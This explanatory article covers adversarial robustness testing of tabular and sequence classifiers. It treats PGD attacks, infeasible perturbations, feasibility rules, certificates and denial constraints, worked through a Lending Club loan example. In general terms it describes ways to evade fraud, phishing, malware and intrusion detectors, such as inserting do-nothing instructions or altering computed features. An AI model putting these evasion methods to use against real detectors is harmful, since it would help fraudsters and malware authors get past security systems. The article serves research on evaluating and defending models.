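# Adversarial robustness scores and infeasible inputs in tabular and sequence models

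## What are robustness scores and infeasible inputs?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it err. To compute a robustness score, researchers alter test inputs within some limit and count how many the model still gets right. Most methods for doing this come from work on images, where nearly any small change to a picture produces another picture. But many small changes to loan applications, network traffic or chess games produce something that could never occur, such as a loan whose monthly instalment contradicts its own terms. Such inputs are called infeasible, and a score based on them can be a poor measure of what a real attacker could do.

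### Evasion attacks and the perturbation budget

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model but not the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the idea to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute misleading inputs for neural networks, called adversarial examples.

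Before running a test, researchers have to define a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, resources and allowed changes to the input. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Image researchers usually define the allowed changes with a single number, the perturbation budget ε.

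Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 papers, give the usual definition. Take a classifier f and an input x whose correct label is y. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The subscript p selects a way of measuring distance. Suppose an attack changes three numbers in an input by 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2. The L0 distance is the number of changed values, 3. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, about 0.24. The L∞ distance is the size of the largest change, 0.2. All inputs within ε of x form an L_p ball around x, and an attack limited only by this ball is an unconstrained attack.

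### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search the ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the reference attack for image classifiers. PGD needs white-box access because it uses the gradient of the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer.

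1. Start at the original input, or at a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For every number in the input, its sign gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
3. Move every number a fixed step α in that direction.
4. If the result lies outside the ball, move it back to the nearest point inside. This is the projection. Then return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

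In symbols, with θ for the model's parameters, L for the loss and Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

The attack increases the loss, so "descent" here refers to descending the loss with its sign reversed. For an L∞ ball, the projection clips each number to within ε of its original value.

PGD grew out of a one-step attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate of a simple classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%. The paper attributes this to small changes adding up across inputs. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by εmn. This shift can be large for an image, which has many inputs, even though no single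 input moves by more than ε.

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They had reason to treat PGD as close to a worst case, but only within the ball, and step 4 checks only distance.

### The two scores

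Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that the two add up to 100% only if the testers attack just the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack.

If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly and an attack turns 600 of those 900 into errors, 300 inputs remain correct. The robust accuracy is 30% (300 of all 1,000 inputs), and the attack success rate is 66.7% (600 of the 900 inputs that were originally correct). The two figures don't add up to 100% because they have different denominators.

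Terminology also varies. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) uses "attack success rate" only for targeted attacks. For untargeted attacks, it reports a misclassification rate, which is the share of predictions that differ between the clean and the altered input, whether or not the prediction on the clean input was correct.

Either score depends on both the model and the attack used to test it. A better search of the same ball can only find more errors, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker with that budget. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Infeasible inputs can have the opposite effect. If some of the counted errors come from records that could not exist, the model looks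 less robust because of failures that no attacker could cause.

### Why small pixel changes made sense

The L_p ball was a reasonable choice for images. Digital images often store each colour value in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not change its output because of differences that the camera or file format would discard. Their best-known demonstration changed the output of a large image classifier with ε = 0.007, about the size of the smallest bit.

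Mądry and colleagues chose the L∞ ball because it roughly captures which images look alike to a person, and they left richer notions of visual similarity to later work. For small ε, every point in the ball that keeps pixel values within range is still an image, at least after rounding. It also looks ordinary to a person and has the same correct label as the original. A tester can ensure all of this by enforcing one inequality, with almost no extra work.

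This works for images because every pixel has the same unit and range, and a camera could in principle record any combination of values. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) note that an attack can alter pixels independently of one another and still produce a similar image, whereas in other domains the altered input must satisfy the domain's rules to represent a real object.

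### Tables and sequences

The columns of a table have different meanings. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) gives the example of salary, age and marital status. Any distance between two such records has to add a difference in money to a difference in years. Testers rescale the columns to make that possible, but the same ε then corresponds to a sum of money in one column and a number of months in another.

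Categories cause a more basic problem. Models take numbers as input, so engineers commonly use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, set to 1 if the record belongs to that category and 0 otherwise. With three card networks, a Visa payment becomes (1, 0, 0) and a Mastercard payment (0, 1, 0). Switching from one to the other changes two columns by 1 each, which is an L∞ distance of 1 and an L2 distance of about 1.41. The mixture (0.5, 0.5, 0) matches no real card, but it is only half as far from the original by either measure. With an L∞ budget below 1, a gradient attack that changes the card network can produce only such invalid mixtures.

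Changing the norm does not fix the approach. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) observe in *CaFA* that L2 and L∞ budgets may let an attack change many fields, while an L0 budget limits the number of fields but lets each one change by any amount.

Fields also depend on one another. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a robustness benchmark for tabular models, lists 360 rules for these dependencies in a botnet traffic dataset with 756 columns, and 9 in a loan dataset with 28 columns.

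In a sequence, what can happen at one step depends on the steps before it. Words, moves and logged events are also discrete, so a chess move, for example, can't be changed slightly. White can open a game by moving the king's pawn two squares and then moving the bishop to c4. Both moves are ordinary on their own, but in the reverse order the bishop move is illegal because the pawn still blocks the bishop.

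### Feature space and problem space

The model receives only numbers that software has computed from the loan or the program. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the set of real objects the problem space Z and the set of number vectors the feature space X. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into a vector x = φ(z). PGD works in feature space, but a real attacker generally has to produce an object in problem space, such as a working Android app, whose features mislead the model.

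Converting an object to a vector is easy, but converting a vector back to an object is often impossible because φ usually has no inverse. Several objects may share one vector, and many vectors correspond to no object. An attacker who edits an app to change one feature will often change others as a by-product. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features.

For this reason, many testers stay in feature space and write down rules that the feature vector of every real object should satisfy. Dyrmishi and colleagues write Ω for the set of rules and X_Ω for the set of vectors that satisfy all of them. If the rules are correct, every real object has a vector in X_Ω. But a vector in X_Ω is guaranteed to correspond to a real object only if Ω captures every constraint in the domain, which a short list of rules seldom does.

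Feasibility also matters in practice because an infeasible input may never reach the model. *TabularBench* sketches a deployment in which a monitoring system checks each incoming record against the constraints and quarantines any that violates them. The attacker may not know all the columns, since the institution computes some internally after the record arrives.

### Kinds of infeasibility

An altered record can be infeasible in several ways, which are worth distinguishing because the fixes range from rounding a value to rebuilding a whole history.

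*Broken encoding.* The card that is half Visa and half Mastercard comes from *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for financial fraud and credit-risk models. A one-hot block is also broken if it has two categories switched on, or none. Silva and colleagues note that an empty block can arise legitimately when an engineer has dropped one category's column, but they count it as invalid because an attack cannot distinguish the two cases.

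An *impossible value* is one that a single field cannot take. Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of a phishing detector with a yes-or-no feature for whether a web page uses the "mailto" function. An attack sets this feature to 0.5, but it can only be 0 or 1. Negative payment amounts and fractional counts are also impossible values.

In a *broken relation between fields*, each value is possible alone, but the values are not possible together. In another example from Ben-Tov and colleagues, an altered web page has 100% empty links and 20% external links. The instalment that contradicts the loan is also a broken relation.

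Some fields are outside the attacker's control. A borrower can choose how much to ask for and can misstate an income, but cannot edit the credit bureau's files. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) froze 19 features in a dataset based on loans from the US platform Lending Club because the lender controls them. Strictly, this is a limit on the attacker's capability. A record with a better credit history is possible, and another applicant may have exactly that record, but this attacker cannot produce it. The 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues still classes such limits as part of feasibility. Zeng and colleagues treat capability and feasibility separately, which is more useful when a tester wants to know why an attack failed.

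An input can be infeasible because its events are in an impossible order. For example, a log may show a refund before the purchase, or a file transfer in a session that has already closed. Checks on single fields cannot catch this because each entry is valid on its own.

Plain PGD does not account for any of the five. On the Lending Club data, it made a neural network misclassify some records, but none of the altered records satisfied the rules.

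### Feasible, plausible, affordable, label-preserving

Writers on the subject often use "realistic" for any of four properties, and a record can have one without the others.

A *feasible* input is one that some real object or event could produce and that would reach the model. A *plausible* input looks ordinary, either statistically or to a human reviewer. Pierazzi and colleagues treat plausibility as something people typically have to judge by hand. An input can have either property without the other. An application for a tiny loan from someone with a very high income is feasible but implausible. A loan record whose instalment is wrong by a few dollars is infeasible but plausible, since a clerk skimming the file would probably not notice the error without doing the arithmetic.

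An *affordable* attack is one that the attacker can pay for. Kireev and colleagues argue that cost should replace similarity as the main limit on attacks on tabular data. Their example is a fraudster whose $200 payment the detector has flagged. Nobody has a reason to care whether a change to $201 is imperceptible, and the fraudster is better off if changing the amount to $2,000 gets the payment through. They replace the distance limit with a cost limit, c(x, x′) ≤ ε, where c can be an amount of money and can differ between raising a value and lowering it. They also define an attack's utility as its gain minus its cost, so an attacker may rationally spend more on a bigger theft.

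An alteration is *label-preserving* if it leaves the correct answer unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether attacks on tabular data must meet this requirement. Dyrmishi and colleagues carry it over from work on images. For example, changing an applicant from employed to unemployed alters only one field, but a lender that then refuses the loan has made no mistake. Kireev and colleagues drop the requirement, arguing that an attacker who succeeds with a feasible record at a cost they can afford is a threat even if the correct answer has changed.

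Much of this disagreement goes away once we distinguish changes to the real situation from changes to the record alone. A payment with a stolen card is fraud at $200 and at $2,000, so changing the amount doesn't change the label. An applicant who falsely claims to have a job changes the record but not the credit risk. An applicant who actually finds a job changes both, and a model that then approves the loan is working properly. Counting that approval as a successful attack would lower the model's robustness score for a correct decision.

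### A loan of 10,000

The instalment rule from the Lending Club data makes all this concrete. For a loan amount L, a monthly interest rate R and a term of T months, the monthly instalment is

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

With L = 10,000, R = 1% and T = 36, the factor (1 + R)ᵀ is about 1.4308 and the instalment is 332.14. Suppose a model predicts default, and a lower instalment would move its prediction towards "will repay". An unconstrained attack can lower that one field to 300. The change is small by the usual measure. If instalments in the dataset run from 0 to 1,600 and the tester rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, the record moves by 0.02, a tenth of the L2 budget of 0.2 that Simonetto and colleagues allowed their attacks on this dataset. But no lender's system would contain the altered record, because the system computes the instalment from the other three fields.

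A feasible change has to move at least one of those fields along with the instalment.

| Change | Amount | Monthly rate | Term (months) | Instalment | Obeys the formula? | Who could bring it about? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1% | 36 | 332.14 | Yes | – |
| Instalment only | 10,000 | 1% | 36 | 300.00 | No | Nobody |
| Smaller loan | 9,032.25 | 1% | 36 | 300.00 | Yes | The borrower |
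| Lower rate | 10,000 | 0.4221% | 36 | 300.00 | Yes | The lender |
| Slightly longer term | 10,000 | 1% | 41 | 298.51 | Yes | Nobody, if the lender does not offer 41 months |
| Much longer term | 10,000 | 1% | 60 | 222.44 | Yes | The borrower, if the lender offers 60 months |

An input can satisfy the instalment formula and still be infeasible. The lower rate gives a valid loan, but the borrower does not set the rate. The 41-month loan also satisfies the formula, but it is infeasible at a lender that offers only 36-month and 60-month terms. At such a lender, no change of term produces an instalment of 300. The borrower has to take the 60-month term, which lowers the instalment to 222.44, a much larger move in feature space than the unconstrained attack made.

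The borrower also repays more over the full life of the 60-month loan, about 13,347 instead of 11,957. Misleading the model this way therefore costs roughly 1,390 in extra interest, which an honest but desperate applicant might accept and which would not matter to someone who never intends to repay.

Reducing the loan is the smallest feasible change that lowers the instalment to 300, but it is also the change that leaves the original label least certain. A person who borrows 9,032 instead of 10,000 owes less each month and may be more likely to repay. If the model's prediction changes from default to repayment, the tester cannot tell from the record alone whether the attack has caused an error or the model has correctly classified a safer loan.

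## Can an infeasible attack still say something about a model?

If a model approves the impossible loan with the 300 instalment, its error can still be informative, even though no lender's system would contain that record. How informative it is depends on whether the tester wants a limit on the damage a real attacker could do or an estimate of that damage. Much of this can be worked out with basic set theory before anyone runs an experiment.

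### The set-inclusion argument

For a test record x, let B be the set of inputs within the perturbation budget and F the set of feasible inputs. An unconstrained attack searches all of B. An attacker who keeps to the same budget but has to produce real records can use only the overlap, B ∩ F. Let A(B) be the true worst-case accuracy over B, meaning the share of test records that the model classifies correctly at every point of B, and define A(B ∩ F) in the same way. Every point of B ∩ F is also in B, so a record that withstands everything in B withstands everything in B ∩ F. Hence

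A(B) ≤ A(B ∩ F).

Within the budget, infeasible inputs can make a model look more vulnerable than it is, but never less. If the tester also freezes the fields that the attacker does not control, the set of allowed inputs shrinks further and the same argument applies.

The inequality does not give the size of the gap, which can differ greatly between records. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) criticises the usual L_p limit for treating all directions and all inputs alike. Feasibility rules depend on both the direction and the input. A borrower with a 36-month loan can switch to 60 months, a borrower who already has 60 months cannot go further, and neither can change the instalment without changing something else.

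### Certificates carry over

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no input within some radius of x changes the model's prediction. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define the limit on that radius as

r* = inf { ‖x − x′‖ₚ : x′ ∈ S, f(x′) ≠ f(x) },

which is the distance to the nearest input in a permitted space S that receives a different prediction. If S shrinks from all vectors to the feasible ones, some of the candidates for "nearest" disappear, so r* can only grow or stay the same. A certificate that covers every vector therefore covers the feasible ones too, and nobody has to write down the feasibility rules to use it.

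In the earlier example of a 10,000 loan, suppose a simple model predicts default whenever the instalment exceeds 300. If any input vector is allowed, the smallest change that flips the prediction is to lower the instalment alone, which is impossible in practice and has a distance of 0.020 after rescaling. Among the changes the borrower can make, the smallest is to take a smaller loan. If loan amounts range from 0 to 40,000, that loan is 0.031 away, because the amount and the instalment both change. A certificate of radius 0.019 is valid in both cases, but over feasible inputs the radius could be almost 0.031.

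Randomised smoothing, a common way to get certificates, classifies many copies of the input with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and then takes a vote. If the winning class gets at least a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up at most p₂, the certified L2 radius is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. Almost every noisy copy of a loan record breaks the instalment formula, yet the guarantee still holds for the voting model. But it may cover less than it appears to. Switching a payment from Visa to Mastercard is a move of 1.41, so a radius of 0.32 rules out no change of card network at all.

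Cullen and colleagues add that a certificate guarantees a constant prediction, which may be wrong. A model that gives every input the same answer is certified everywhere. An attacker's altered record can also be certified if it is far enough inside the wrong class. Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2022) point out in *Multi-SpacePhish* that real attackers need not stay inside the certified radius.

### How the same score can understate vulnerability

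The borrower in the loan example can switch to a 60-month term. If the dataset has only 36-month and 60-month loans and the tester rescales the term to run from 0 to 1, that switch has a length of at least 1, five times the budget of 0.2 used on the Lending Club data. An attack with that budget therefore excludes the switch, even though the borrower only has to tick a different box.

Attackers can modify malicious software with even less effort. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) observe that an attacker can insert many instructions that do nothing. This makes a large change by any L_p norm but preserves the malicious function. Removing a single JavaScript tag is a tiny change but may break the attack. An L_p ball around a malicious file can therefore exclude working variants and include broken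 ones.

The problem also exists for images. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) tested a classifier of handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Nobody had yet broken the classifier within that limit. The test ignored the limit and changed only background pixels more than two pixels away from the strokes. The digits stayed readable, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also caused misclassification, in a median of 6 tries and with no knowledge of the model.

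A score can also be too high because the attack missed errors inside the ball. If M(B) is the robust accuracy measured with that attack, then M(B) ≥ A(B). Gilmer and colleagues call such scores potentially loose bounds "in the wrong direction", and count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported.

A model can appear more robust against an attacker with more freedom. Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion. It is a sign of a poor search, and it also occurs in constrained tests. On the Lending Club data, Zeng and colleagues found an average of 2,832 feasible prediction changes with an attack limited to fields the borrower can influence, compared with 2,071 with an attack free to change any field.

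Both M(B) and A(B ∩ F) lie above A(B), so either may be larger. An unconstrained test is therefore guaranteed to be conservative if it gives the true worst case or a certificate, but not if it gives the result of running PGD.

These errors can cancel out. Suppose a model classifies 100 records correctly and an unconstrained attack fools it on 50, giving a robust accuracy of 50%. For 40 of those 50, only infeasible inputs cause an error, while the other 10 can be attacked with feasible ones. Of the 50 records that withstood the attack, 8 have a feasible error within the budget that the search missed, and 32 can be misclassified after a feasible change larger than the budget. A real attacker can then fool the model on 10 + 8 + 32 = 50 records. The score is right, but only 10 of the records that failed the test are vulnerable to a real attacker. A lender that used the test to choose applications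 for manual review would review 40 safe applications and miss 40 vulnerable ones.

### Rankings need not survive

Testers often use scores only to choose between models. Infeasible inputs may distort this comparison, because the inequality holds for each model separately and does not guarantee that such inputs lower every model's score equally.

Suppose model P errs on 60 of 100 records when an attacker can make any change within the budget, but on only 5 when the changes must be feasible. Model Q errs on 30 either way. P then scores 40% under unconstrained attack and 95% under feasible attack, while Q scores 70% under both. A bank that chooses by the unconstrained score picks Q, which leaves 30 records vulnerable to feasible attacks instead of 5. Excluding infeasible inputs reverses the ranking because it raises P's score by 55 points, more than Q's 30-point lead, and leaves Q's score unchanged.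 Zeng and colleagues found that model rankings changed on real fraud data when they discarded infeasible attacks.

Two models can have different unconstrained scores while behaving identically on every feasible record. For example, a dataset might store an applicant's income twice, per year and per month, and rescale both columns so that they always hold the same number. One model approves applicants whose annual figure is at least 0.5, and the other approves those for whom the average of the two columns is at least 0.5. Both models make the same decision on every genuine record because the two columns are equal.

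For an applicant at 0.4, an unconstrained attack can fool the first model by moving one column by 0.1. The smallest attack that fools the second model moves both columns by 0.1, an L2 distance of 0.141. A test with a budget of 0.12 therefore rates the first model as vulnerable and the second as robust. But a feasible change has to move both columns together, so changing either model's decision takes a distance of 0.141. The test results differ because the models divide their weight differently between two columns that always match in reality.

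Some comparisons between models remain valid. If one model's predictions are certified correct throughout B for 80% of records, its accuracy under feasible attacks within the budget is at least 80%. If a constrained attack with the same budget reduces another model's accuracy to 70%, that model's worst-case accuracy is at most 70%. The first model therefore has higher worst-case accuracy under feasible attacks within that budget, regardless of how either model scores under PGD.

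### The dispute over norm-bounded threat models

Gilmer and colleagues surveyed research in which well over fifty papers used nearly the same rules, giving the attacker a random test image and allowing changes of up to ε. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make a change no human could detect, and found no compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture, because their viewers will tolerate it.

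Goodfellow and colleagues say they meant the L_p problem as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions mostly optimised the score directly and did not seem to carry over. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both papers, added in a footnote that studying small changes can still be useful basic research if it reveals something about how deep networks work.

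*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) is the best-known defence of these tests. It concedes that L_p threat models are "highly limited" and don't match real threats, but defends them because they are exact. Without a stated set of allowed changes, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. The paper also argues that a model that fails against L_p changes will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic threat models.

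For images this inference is reasonable, because nearly every point in a small ball is a possible picture, so an error in B is usually an error in B ∩ F as well. For tables the inference can fail. Model P, for example, errs on 60 records when the attack can use any point in the ball, but on only 5 when the attack must be feasible. For binary features, Carlini and colleagues suggest counting changed fields, and they note that for malware the size of the change may not matter as long as the program still causes harm. Testers go wrong when they apply the inference to loan records without the assumption that supports it.

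More recently, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defended the ball in *Position* because it makes methods comparable, and they described robustness within it as necessary but not sufficient for overall robustness. They write that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved, and that research on language models, which usually sets no limit on the input, has made progress harder to measure. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that robustness research mainly seeks long-term insight into neural networks, and that protecting deployed systems immediately is a lesser aim.

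There is a strong case for a shared, exact test, but the test doesn't have to use the L_p ball, because a published list of feasibility rules defines a set just as exactly. The claim that robustness in the ball is necessary also depends on the image assumption, since P is robust to feasible changes but not robust in the ball.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, raised a different objection, about how attackers behave. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's working detector had been uncertain about. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data, and in a small subset of the rest they found evasion tricks known for decades. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors,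 the first- and third-place teams used only their knowledge of the field and made 320 and 608 queries, respectively.

This evidence has limits. When an attacker fools a detector completely, the detector is confident in its wrong answer, so the page is never grouped with the uncertain cases. Victims also may not know how an attacker got through. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that they could not yet prove whether real attackers use gradients.

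*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best, so a gradient attack can stand in for that attacker. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) disagrees in the case of network intrusion detection, arguing that outsiders there can't see the model's gradients or query it freely, and that the features are correlated and constrained.

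That last argument combines two objections that call for different remedies. The first is that attackers lack gradients. If so, a gradient attack may overestimate how quickly they would find an error, but they could still find it. The second is that the altered traffic cannot exist, in which case no attacker can produce it, however long they search. The 2025 reply answers only the first objection. A tester can address the second and still use gradients by restricting the search to feasible inputs.

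### Bounds, faults and diagnosis

Unconstrained tests have three main defences outside the argument about images.

The appeal to caution is sound for certificates, but a cautious bound may be too loose to use. If a model's worst-case accuracy is 5% over the ball and 95% over its feasible part, a bound of "at least 5%" is true but doesn't help anyone decide whether to deploy the model. Caution can also lower accuracy if developers act on it. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy by c points on ordinary inputs and raises it by g points on attacked ones. It raises overall accuracy only if the share of attacked inputs exceeds c/(c + g). With c = 2 and g = 40, that share is about 5%. If only 5 of those 40 points concern feasible attacks, it rises to about 29%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for an image model, which was worth using only if attackers following the tested rules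 were present at least 7.1% of the time.

A second defence is that faulty software does send infeasible records to models. Yuan and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker with access to the system that processes the data can make changes that are impossible from outside. In their experiments on phishing detectors, combining changes to the web page with changes to its computed features could cut the detection rate from 0.95 to 0. This threat is real but much narrower than an unconstrained score suggests. An intruder who can rewrite features may also be able to rewrite the model's output, which is why Carlini and colleagues place tampering with the data pipeline outside the scope of ordinary defences against adversarial examples.

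The ball also represents accidental faults poorly. If a program stores a monthly rate of 1% as 1 where the model expects 0.01, the field is wrong by a factor of 100, far beyond any small budget. A worst-case test does have an advantage over random trials for rare faults inside the ball. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. A proof that no error exists within the ball would cover all such faults. But finding an error doesn't show how often a fault will trigger it or whether a validity check would reject the record first. A tester worried about faulty software would learn more by injecting the faults it produces, such as swapped units, missing values and stale fields, with the checks switched on.

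The third defence, that infeasible attacks help diagnose a model, is the strongest. If lowering the instalment alone flips a prediction, the model is using the instalment column as a separate signal and doesn't check it against the amount, rate and term. An engineer could respond by, for instance, dropping the column or adding a consistency check. As the two income models show, the finding describes how a model calculates its prediction, which matters if a bug makes the columns disagree, but it doesn't establish whether any applicant could exploit that calculation.

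### Inputs with no correct label

All these uses assume that the model's answer on the altered input can be wrong. The usual definition of an adversarial example ensures this by stipulating that the altered input x′ has the same label as the original x. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation. Nobody can label every possible vector by hand, so testers assume that a point close enough to a labelled one shares its label.

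It is natural to assume that the correct label stays the same when an instalment is wrong by a few cents, since a loan officer would see a typing error and judge the loan as before. But no real payment is half Visa and half Mastercard, so "fraud" is no more correct a label for such an input than "legitimate". The input may be close to a real payment in L2 distance, but that closeness comes from how the card type is encoded.

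A tester can still observe instability, f(x′) ≠ f(x), without a correct label. Whether instability is a defect depends on where it occurs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the goal of robust learning as stable predictions around typical data, not necessarily across the whole vector space. A model has to output a prediction for every vector, including those far from any real record. Since training never penalised its predictions there, changes in them may have no consequence.

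The sensible response to a half-Visa card is to reject it. A bank can do this with a check before the model or with a model that can abstain. A standard robustness test allows neither. It counts a prediction of "fraud" or "legitimate" as a success only if it matches the original payment's label, even though a fraudulent payment and an honest one may be altered into the same mixed record.

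## Who decides which inputs are feasible, and how is it checked?

A bank that wants to reject infeasible inputs like the half-Visa card before they reach the model needs a list of rules, as does a tester who wants to keep them out of a robustness score. Most testers write the rules by hand. In a review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 19 explicitly enforced relations between fields. Of those, 14 took the relations from domain knowledge, and five used software to extract them from data. Both kinds of list contain errors, which change the score.

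### Rules written by hand

Simonetto and colleagues defined a small language for feasibility rules. Its numeric expressions consist of constants, fields and the fields' values before the attack, which a tester can add, subtract, multiply or divide. A rule compares two expressions or limits a field to a list of values. Testers can join rules with "and" or "or".

This language can express most of what experts know. A range is a comparison with a constant. A frozen field must equal its original value, and a count that the attacker can only raise must be at least its original value. The conditional rule "if a web address contains 'http', it contains a slash" becomes "the number of 'http's is 0, or the number of slashes is above 0". The instalment formula is harder to write because the language has no operator for powers. A tester can write one version for 36 months and another for 60, each with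 the power written out as repeated multiplication, and join them with "or".

The 2021 study wrote rules for four datasets:

| Dataset | Frozen fields | Relations between fields | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 19 | 3 linear, 7 non-linear | The instalment formula |
| Botnet traffic | 324 | 326 linear, 34 non-linear | A packet has at most 1,500 bytes |
| Windows malware | 88 | 4 linear, 3 non-linear | A program has at least as many imported functions as the features flag individually |
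| Phishing addresses | Not given | 7 linear, 7 if-then | The hostname is no longer than the full address |

A checker turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For a = b the penalty is |a − b|, and for a ≤ b it is max(0, a − b). For a strict inequality a < b, it is max(0, a − b + τ), where τ is a tiny constant. For a list of allowed values, the penalty is the distance to the nearest one. The penalty for two rules joined by "and" is the sum of their penalties, and for "or" it is the smaller of the two. The 10,000 loan with an instalment of 300 has a penalty of 32.14 before any rescaling. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) uses a more general form, in which every rule is an inequality g(x) ≤ b. An equation such as the instalment formula becomes two inequalities, one in each direction.

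A checker that requires a penalty of zero would reject some genuine records. For the original loan, the formula gives an instalment of 332.143, but a lender's system stores 332.14. The checker in *TabularBench*, by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), therefore allows penalties up to a set tolerance. If the tolerance is too large, however, the checker can accept impossible inputs. For example, an altered web address might contain one "http" and no slashes. The penalty for "no 'http's" is 1 and the penalty for "more than 0 slashes" is only τ, so the "or" rule returns τ. With any tolerance above τ, the checker accepts this impossible address. Writing the second half as "at least 1 slash" raises the penalty to 1, so the checker rejects the address at any tolerance below 1.

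When an attack produces a record that fails the feasibility check, *TabularBench* restores the original record and counts it as correctly classified. Every rejected record therefore makes the model look more robust, even if the checker was wrong to reject it.

Some hand-written rules also come from the data. For the Lending Club loans, *TabularBench* sets each field's range to the lowest and highest values in the training set. An applicant could earn more than anyone in that set, but the checker would reject the application. The number of rules can also be unclear. The benchmark's main text lists nine relations for this dataset, all non-linear, while its appendix lists ten, three of them linear, so anyone who wants to reproduce a score needs the checker's code.

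### Denial constraints

Experts are expensive, and many public datasets come with no one who can explain the columns. After an extensive search, *TabularBench* found only five public datasets that met its requirements, including that the relations between features be known or easy to infer. Database researchers have a similar problem when they clean data and have developed ways to mine rules automatically.

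The type of rule that Ben-Tov and colleagues mine for their attack system, CaFA, is called a denial constraint. It lists conditions that can't all hold at once for a pair of records. Chu, Ilyas and Papotti, in *Discovering Denial Constraints*, give the example that an American cannot have a lower salary and a higher tax rate than someone else in the same state. In general, a denial constraint has the form

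for all records t and t′: not (P₁ and P₂ and … and Pₘ),

where each P compares a field of t with a field of t′ using =, ≠, <, >, ≤ or ≥.

Livshits, Heidari and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Denial Constraints*, use an example table of 15 taxpayers. Three of them are enough to show how a constraint works:

| Person | State | Income | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | Washington | 49,000 | 6,800 |
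| Jeff | Washington | 56,000 | 7,800 |
| Alice | New York | 28,000 | 2,400 |

The constraint is

not (t.State = t′.State and t.Income > t′.Income and t.Tax ≤ t′.Tax).

Under this rule, anyone who earns more than another person in the same state must also pay more tax. All three rows satisfy it, because Jeff earns more than Sam and pays more tax, and Alice lives in a different state from both.

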